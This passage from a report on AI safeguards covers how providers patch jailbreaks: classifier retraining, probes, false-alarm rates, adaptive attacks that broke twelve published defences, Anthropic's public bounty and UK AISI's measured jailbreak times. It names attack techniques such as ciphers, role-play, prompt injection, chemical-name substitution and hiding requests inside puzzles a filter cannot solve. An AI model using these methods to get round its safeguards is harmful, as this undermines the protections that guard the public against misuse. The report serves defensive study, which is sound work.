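Training the classifier worked best. With one example of each attack, it reduced the success of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, averaged over GPT-4o and two small open models. The reduction was 93.6% against altered versions, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher. Text patterns also worked well against the original attacks but much less well against the altered ones, probably because they match an attack's wording rather than its purpose.

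Much of the benefit came from the generated examples. When the researchers repeated the one observed example instead, attacks on the trained classifier succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variations. Generating more variations helped more than using a stronger model to write them.

Refusals of harmless requests barely rose, but the test was favourable. Peng and colleagues measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT that they also used for the harmless examples in training. They acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adapted to that collection. They also chose the altered attacks themselves, whereas a real attacker could keep testing the patched system and change tactics each time.

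The approach also depends on the provider noticing the attack and patching it before much harm is done. It is a reasonable defence if an attacker needs weeks of help, but a poor one if a single answer is enough.

### Patching every few days

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier meant to adapt to new attacks without relying on reports of them. The classifier measures how far each input is from the text it was trained on, treats very unusual inputs as possible new attacks, and updates itself using them. It reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two updates, compared with four for Meta's LlamaGuard.

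But some harmful requests look ordinary. When researchers at the Chinese security company Sangfor and two universities tested AdaptiveGuard, it never reacted to two new categories of misinformation, because the wording was not unusual.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a patching system that Sangfor has used since April 2026 for the classifier it sells to businesses. The paper is unusually specific about what happens during patching and how long it takes.

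| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples | 2 hours |
| Language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless conversations | 5 hours |
| Automated checks remove bad examples and select the most useful ones | 3 hours |
| Sangfor trains a new version of the classifier | 6 hours |
| Extra training corrects remaining errors, if necessary | 8 hours |

A patch takes 16 to 24 hours in total, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand.

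Half of the generated conversations are harmless, and many of them closely resemble the attack. If the attack rewrites requests in classical Chinese, for example, the classifier also needs harmless requests in classical Chinese, or it may learn to block anything written in that style. To choose training examples, the system runs the current classifier on each conversation eight times. It keeps every conversation that the classifier ever gets wrong or is uncertain about, and only some of the easy ones.

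This process can correct false alarms as well as missed attacks. Sangfor's original classifier caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts, but it also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. The patch reduced the share of harmless prompts blocked to 1.7% and barely changed the share of harmful ones caught. The original classifier also missed most requests for help with gambling, and the patch raised the share it caught from 42.6% to 98.9%.

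Sangfor has a numerical rule for release, based on a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags. The system releases a patch if the patch scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. If the patch scores below 90 on the new threat, the system starts again with fresh examples. In all other cases, it tries the extra training. After two failures, a person takes over.

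In its first two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats, whereas staff had previously handled three or four a month. It failed on an attack in a language that has little training data and that the models generating the examples also write badly. The classifier's scores on six general safety tests changed little over six rounds of patching, and mostly rose.

These are a company's results for its own product, although the patched classifier also did well on three attacks that the researchers reproduced from other people's papers. The larger limitation is that the system handles only single requests or exchanges, so it can't yet patch an attack like Crescendo. Ming and colleagues keep a person at the start of the process because an attacker could otherwise try to corrupt the classifier by feeding misleading examples into its training.

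### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic builds its classifiers from a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules describe what to allow and what to block. The version for chemical weapons, for example, allows questions about the properties of household chemicals but not about scaling up production of restricted ones. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new training data from them.

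A model without refusal training writes requests that cover each rule, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Other programs translate and paraphrase the results or disguise them with known jailbreaks. A model also generates new attacks, including long prompts and conversations with several turns. Anthropic adds ordinary harmless text and trains the classifiers on all of it.

The 2025 system had two classifiers. The input classifier checked the user's prompt and was also trained to block attempts to agree on a secret code with the model. The output classifier checked only the answer. After every token, it estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer as soon as the estimate passed a threshold. The system could therefore intervene without making the user wait for a finished answer.

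Bounty participants attacked an early prototype for an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, and none got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product.

To make a practical version, Sharma and colleagues expanded the list of permitted content, used a smaller model and reset the thresholds. On automated tests about chemical weapons, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers increased the computation required by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000.

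The best evidence of the classifiers' strength and the acceptable refusal rate therefore came from different systems. In a later public challenge with another version, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, and four of them answered all eight questions. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours.

### A cheaper first check and a fuller second one

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 version, which replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and answer together. This made disguised answers easier to recognise but took 50% more compute to run than the old pair.

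The team reduced the compute needed by checking most conversations only once. A small classifier checked everything and passed anything suspicious to a larger one. The small classifier could be oversensitive because its false alarms led to another check, not a refusal. It used about a third as much compute as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the two together used 1/3 + 0.1, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the larger one on everything. OpenAI's system is similar, except that its first check looks for a dangerous topic, not a jailbreak.

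Most of the remaining cost came from the first check. The team therefore replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple detector that reads numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of the model's internal activations at one token, and w and b are weights the probe learns in training. The function σ converts the result into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. The team estimates that a probe on one open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

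Training a probe is harder than the formula implies because the training labels cover whole conversations, and a harmful conversation often begins harmlessly. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to flag ordinary openings. The team therefore gave more weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores. They also averaged the probe's output over 16 tokens during training, so that one strange word would not make the whole answer appear harmful.

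In the finished system, the probe watches every conversation and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combines both:

score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

These are raw scores, before conversion to probabilities. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. If the cut-off were zero, the system would let the answer through, although the probe alone would have stopped it. Combining the two helps because they tend to make different mistakes.

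The table compares the four designs. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the older system | High-risk jailbreaks per thousand attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
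| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The improvement in security is less certain. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none if attempts were independent. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the final system, but experts outside the bounty used automated tools to find some for the design with a small classifier followed by a larger one.

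Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two rates come from different experiments with different classifiers. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the old and new designs directly, the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The final system refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

### The false-alarm problem

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% can mean that nearly every flag is a mistake, because so few conversations are harmful.

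Suppose a service handles 100 million chats a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful chats finds 950 and misses 50. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless chats, it produces about 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

| Harmless chats wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Harmful chats caught | Share of flags that are correct |
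|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 950 | 0.9% |
| 0.05% | 50,000 | 950 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 950 | 49% |

The result depends heavily on how common harmful chats are. If one chat in 1,000 were harmful, the classifier in the top row would catch 95,000 harmful chats, and about half of its flags would be correct. Providers don't publish the true share, and they can't measure it exactly because they don't know how many attacks they miss.

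The same arithmetic makes laboratory scores misleading. The classifier in the top row would have an F1 score of about 97 on a test set in which half the chats are harmful, but about 2 on the service's real traffic. Judging by Sangfor's published results, its gambling test was about half harmful and its role-play test about two-thirds harmful. Sangfor's release rule is a sensible way to compare two versions of a classifier, but it doesn't measure how many customers a patch will wrongly block.

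A provider can't solve this by having people check every flag. At two minutes each, checking 100,000 flags would take more than 400 people a full eight-hour day.

Waiting for several flags before acting against a user reduces wrongful bans, but not enough to make bans automatic. Suppose the 100 million chats come from 10 million users who each have ten a day. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of chats at random, about 36,000 harmless users would collect three or more flags in a month. Real errors are also concentrated among certain users. A biologist who asks about viruses all day may trigger the classifier repeatedly, while most people never do. An average refusal rate doesn't show this. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

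A provider can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a flag, but the classifier will then miss more attacks. Anthropic did the opposite for Fable 5 and accepted more false alarms than in any earlier launch. A better solution is to make the classifier more accurate. When Anthropic later relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards, it rewrote the constitution with advice from experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful requests and research that could have both good and harmful uses.

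### Which layer to change

A classifier isn't always the right layer to patch. The next table compares the options.

| Remedy | Speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the system prompt | No training needed | Can lose influence in a long conversation |
| Retrain a classifier | 16–24 hours at Sangfor, often 1–10 days at Anthropic | False alarms |
| Give the model more refusal training | Not public | Can change unrelated behaviour |
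| Retrain a detector of internal activity | Not public | Depends on one model's internals |
| Ban accounts | Immediate after a decision | Attackers can open new accounts |
| Send flagged requests to a weaker model | Immediate once a classifier flags them | Worse answers to harmless requests |
| Exempt verified professionals | Depends on manual checks | Excludes people who can't get verified |

Editing the system prompt is the simplest option and suits narrow problems, such as a single phrase or fictional setting. In Lowet and Kurzeja's tests, system prompts did little against attacks spread over several turns.

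A provider can instead write new instructions for each request. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to assess the user's message. The system blocks the message if it is clearly dangerous, and otherwise gives the main model a short risk report to read before it. A quick version makes a single assessment, while a slower one uses an AI agent to investigate long or disguised requests. Both made attacks less successful in the researchers' tests without changing the main model. SafeEnd is a simpler form of the same idea that adds one example of a refusal after the user's question. To look for harmful passages hidden in long inputs, a provider can have the classifier check short segments, as in *LongGuard*, which also requires no retraining.

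Further refusal training addresses the cause more directly, and it still works where no classifier is running. But it changes the model that every customer uses, so the provider has to retest the model's other abilities. No major provider has published how long this takes for a reported jailbreak. Providers may prefer to block an attack with a classifier first and then train the next model to resist it, though they rarely say which jailbreaks they have handled this way.

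Tools that act inside the model could allow a more flexible response. Lowet and Kurzeja's constitutional adapters have an adjustable strength, so a provider could make the model more cautious in one suspicious conversation without ending it. But at the default strength, they raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. The researchers tested them only on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

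Bans mainly hinder attacks that need many attempts, such as Best-of-N. Anthropic has also made repeated attempts more expensive. Since at least September 2026, it has charged for some requests that its classifiers block before the model answers, including those about biology. The company says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks, and it charges only in the categories where false alarms are rarest.

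Sending flagged requests to a weaker model makes a false alarm less annoying, because the user still gets an answer. If Fable 5 users turn this off, a flagged conversation pauses instead and they can edit the message. Anthropic tells developers which classifier blocked a request. This helps them find out why a harmless request failed, but it can also help an attacker work out which check to target.

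The switch can also make a model hard to evaluate. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 at launch. The system refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Some organisations also withheld private test questions because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days.

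Verified access helps professionals whose requests look the same as an attacker's. Anthropic checks an organisation's legitimacy, security and record of following its rules, then exempts it from particular classifiers. It still monitors these customers and can switch the classifiers back on. An attacker who steals an approved customer's access key gets the exemption too, so the company pays to monitor for leaked keys. In 2025 it offered exemptions only to organisations it already had a relationship with, which left out independent researchers and laboratories it didn't know.

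## Do the patches hold?

Whether a patch holds depends on what someone tries against it. The reported prompt is the easiest to block. A close variant, such as the same trick in a different fictional setting, is harder to stop, and a determined attacker looking for something new is harder still. If the reported prompt now fails but a variant works, the provider and the person who found the jailbreak can honestly disagree about whether it is fixed.

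Anthropic says the classifier it trained after Amazon's report blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. But Kuszmar says his Inception prompts still worked on Claude about 20 months after Anthropic first heard of them, and Mindgard found variants that got around OpenAI's new image safeguards. As for new attacks, UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

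### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences with attacks tailored to each. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

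The automated attacks all ran in a loop. A program proposed prompts, scored how well each one worked, and used the best to propose better ones. In one version, a language model wrote the prompts and was trained on which ones succeeded. In another, a language model altered the most promising prompts from each round. A third used gradients, which the researchers found less reliable.

| Defence | How it is supposed to work | Threat tested | Success of the adaptive attack |
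|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Prompt injection | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after the untrusted text | Prompt injection | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt that a program has optimised | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
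| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the text | Prompt injection | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the text | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

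Attacks succeeded far less often in the standard tests. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had kept the success rate of a benchmark's ready-made attacks as low as 1%, and Meta SecAlign's reported rate was 2%.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 people. On a selection of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants as a group succeeded every time. This result compares one program with hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the program.

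The study is weaker evidence about jailbreaks than its headline result suggests, because it tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against them. It also gave attackers ample computing power and let those attacking a filter see its confidence score for each verdict. A real attacker usually learns only whether the message got through, and may lose the account by trying. The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how difficult that would be.

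None of the 12 was Anthropic's or OpenAI's production classifier, but UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking later got past both with much less feedback.

### Why tests on known attacks mislead

The main problem with testing a defence on a fixed list of attacks is that the attacks aren't adapted to it. A filter that stores 500 known jailbreaks and blocks only exact copies would cut the attack success rate to zero on a test made up of those 500 prompts, but anyone could get past it by changing a word.

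Real defences generalise better than that, but developers often use known attacks to design or train them, so a good score on similar attacks partly measures memorisation. Public lists of attack prompts also become less useful as tests over time, because the prompts were listed for beating earlier models and every developer can then train against them. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were "often among the easiest to break" with new attacks.

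Researchers had already learned this with image recognition, where an attacker changes a few pixels to make a model misread a picture. Training on a fixed set of altered pictures failed quickly against new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the current model throughout its training did help, but it protected only against the type of attack used. Doing the same for language models is difficult because attack programs are slower and less reliable on text, and the range of possible attacks is much wider.

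An automated judge adds another source of error, because an adaptive attack may fool the judge instead of the model. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked their successes by hand.

A list of old attacks is still useful because a provider can rerun it after every change to make sure that known prompts keep failing, but it is little help in predicting the next attack.

### Anthropic's public challenge

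From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic ran the best public test of whether a defence can withstand attackers who are free to devise their own methods. Anyone could try to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by the company's classifiers, to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it (about 11 hours each) and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model.

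Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another had a method that Anthropic considered borderline because it involved feeding the model parts of the last answer and reworking the prompt for some other questions. The remaining two got detailed answers to all the questions, but no single method of theirs met the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

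The most successful techniques were ciphers, role-play, prompt injection and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words. These were all familiar kinds of attack, but the winners found versions that the classifiers missed, so the line between a "variant" and a "new attack" is not very sharp.

The contest was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions in a laboratory to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally investigate suspicious accounts and patch the weaknesses it found. But a real attacker has no seven-day deadline, and since all four successes came at the end, a longer contest would probably have produced more.

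Willison was disappointed that Anthropic's earlier bounty, on a prototype, counted only universal jailbreaks, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. He has a point, since someone who needs only one answer doesn't have to find a universal jailbreak. Partial successes were common in the public challenge, where all 339 participants passed the first question, though that question asked about safety precautions and may have been among the least dangerous.

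### How many hours it takes an expert

UK AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two leading systems that came out six months apart. Getting answers about biological misuse took ten minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one. The answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

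The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. The progress is real, but the experts broke the earlier system in ten minutes using a jailbreak that was already public, whereas they had to invent a new one for the later system, which took seven hours. The ten minutes therefore mostly show that a company had left a known hole open. If the earlier system had blocked the public jailbreak, the experts would have needed longer, and the ratio would have been smaller.

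The seven hours also cover only the time spent finding the jailbreak. Someone who is given a working prompt can use it in minutes. However, the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its own staff to develop one.

The improvement didn't extend to every model. The institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and that some answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Davies reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

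In 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute, which had worked with the company on the flaw, could not verify how well the final version worked.

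The two tests covered different subjects, so the fall from seven hours to six does not show that the safeguards got weaker. Davies said in 2025 that jailbreaks for subjects other than biology took about ten minutes on one model. If cyberattacks were among those subjects, six hours would be a big improvement.

There is no comparable figure for OpenAI's newest models. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, measures what the models can do with their cyber safeguards switched off. The series may also become harder to continue. In September, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. The December test suggests that OpenAI, at least, was still giving it some access.

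A safeguard can be worth having even if it eventually fails. The institute argues that strong defences on the most capable models create an "adaptation buffer", which gives defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Hospitals could use that time to improve their disease surveillance, for example, or software companies could fix flaws that a new model can find. How long the buffer lasts depends on how soon someone releases a similar model with weaker protection.

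### Why no filter can catch everything

Ball and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some failures are unavoidable if a filter has less computing power than the model it guards. Their result is a mathematical version of Wei and colleagues' point about filters that can't read Base64.

Suppose the filter can do 10 units of computing on each message and the model can do 1,000. Someone locks a request inside a puzzle that takes 100 units to solve. The model can solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter can't. The filter can't tell a harmful locked request from a harmless one, so it has to block both or let both through. Checking the answer instead doesn't necessarily help, because the model could lock its answer in a similar puzzle for the user to open later.

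Under the paper's assumptions, an attacker can make harmful prompts that no filter with a limited computing budget can distinguish from ordinary harmless ones. Blocking anything that looks like a puzzle therefore wouldn't solve the problem, because a filter that stopped the harmful prompts would also block ordinary users.

The result depends on several assumptions, including the cryptographic assumption that some puzzles can't be solved with much less computing than their designer intended. The model must also be able to solve the puzzle and follow what it finds inside. The proof shows that such models can exist, but not that today's chat models will solve any suitable puzzle in the middle of a conversation. In practice, complicated ciphers often make models' answers less accurate.

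The argument also concerns filters that check only the text going in and out of the model. Anthropic's newest classifier system includes a probe that reads the model's internal activations. If the model has to decode a request to answer it, those activations may show what the request was, even though the text doesn't. That gives providers a good reason to do some of the checking inside the model, although attackers can try to fool the probe too.

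Ordinary filters can still be useful. A proof that some attacks will always get through does not show how many people can devise them, how often they work or how much they worsen the model's answers. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tried, but still recommend filters as a "useful—but limited" part of a defence because they stop less sophisticated attackers. A provider can also give a filter more computing power when it matters, as Anthropic does when it checks past conversations.

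### Do old jailbreaks come back?

Showing that an old jailbreak has returned requires records of it working, failing after a patch, and working again on a later version. No public case includes all three. Kuszmar's account comes closest, but nobody has published a test showing that Claude refused the Inception prompts in between.

There is much better evidence that old jailbreaks simply keep working. The ten-minute success in UK AISI's comparison came from a publicly known method, and FAR.AI found that a prompt published for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. There is no sign in either case that the developer had fixed the problem and then undone the fix.

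A patched jailbreak could still plausibly return in a new model. Each model gets fresh refusal training, which may not cover a prompt that an earlier model learned to refuse. An old prompt can also start working for the first time because the new model can decode a cipher that its predecessor couldn't. A classifier can protect successive models, but only on the subjects it covers and only if it still detects the attack.

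Sangfor's release rule limits how much a patch may weaken protection against earlier threats, which shows that routine checks of this kind are practical. The large American providers could publish similar results without revealing any prompts by reporting how many past jailbreaks they retested and how many still worked.

The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version, but can't change the copies people have already downloaded. Anyone running one of those copies can also switch off any separate filters. An old jailbreak may therefore keep working for as long as people use the old version.

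### Anthropic pauses new releases

A more capable model doesn't necessarily resist jailbreaks better. When UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). If abilities improve and safeguards stay the same, a jailbreak of the same difficulty becomes more dangerous.

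On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", a passage quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The pause delayed some launches, and Anthropic also delayed the full internal use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

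At the same time, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, and some headlines treated the two decisions as one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that he described the training delay as a precaution that was not prompted by an incident. She adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

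The release pause is significant because Anthropic has published more evidence for its classifiers than any other provider. It judged them good enough for its current models but not for the next ones. But the quoted passage doesn't include a measure of the standard, which could be a number of expert hours, a success rate on known attacks or a limit on false alarms. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the classifiers fell short, or check the company's decision when it resumes releases.

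The pause also does not affect other companies' models, which an attacker can use instead. FAR.AI launched its leaderboard with a proposed Minimal Standard for Safeguards. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the standard consists entirely of defences that some developers already run in production. Bringing weakly protected models such as Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro up to that standard would probably stop more attackers than another improvement to Claude's classifiers.
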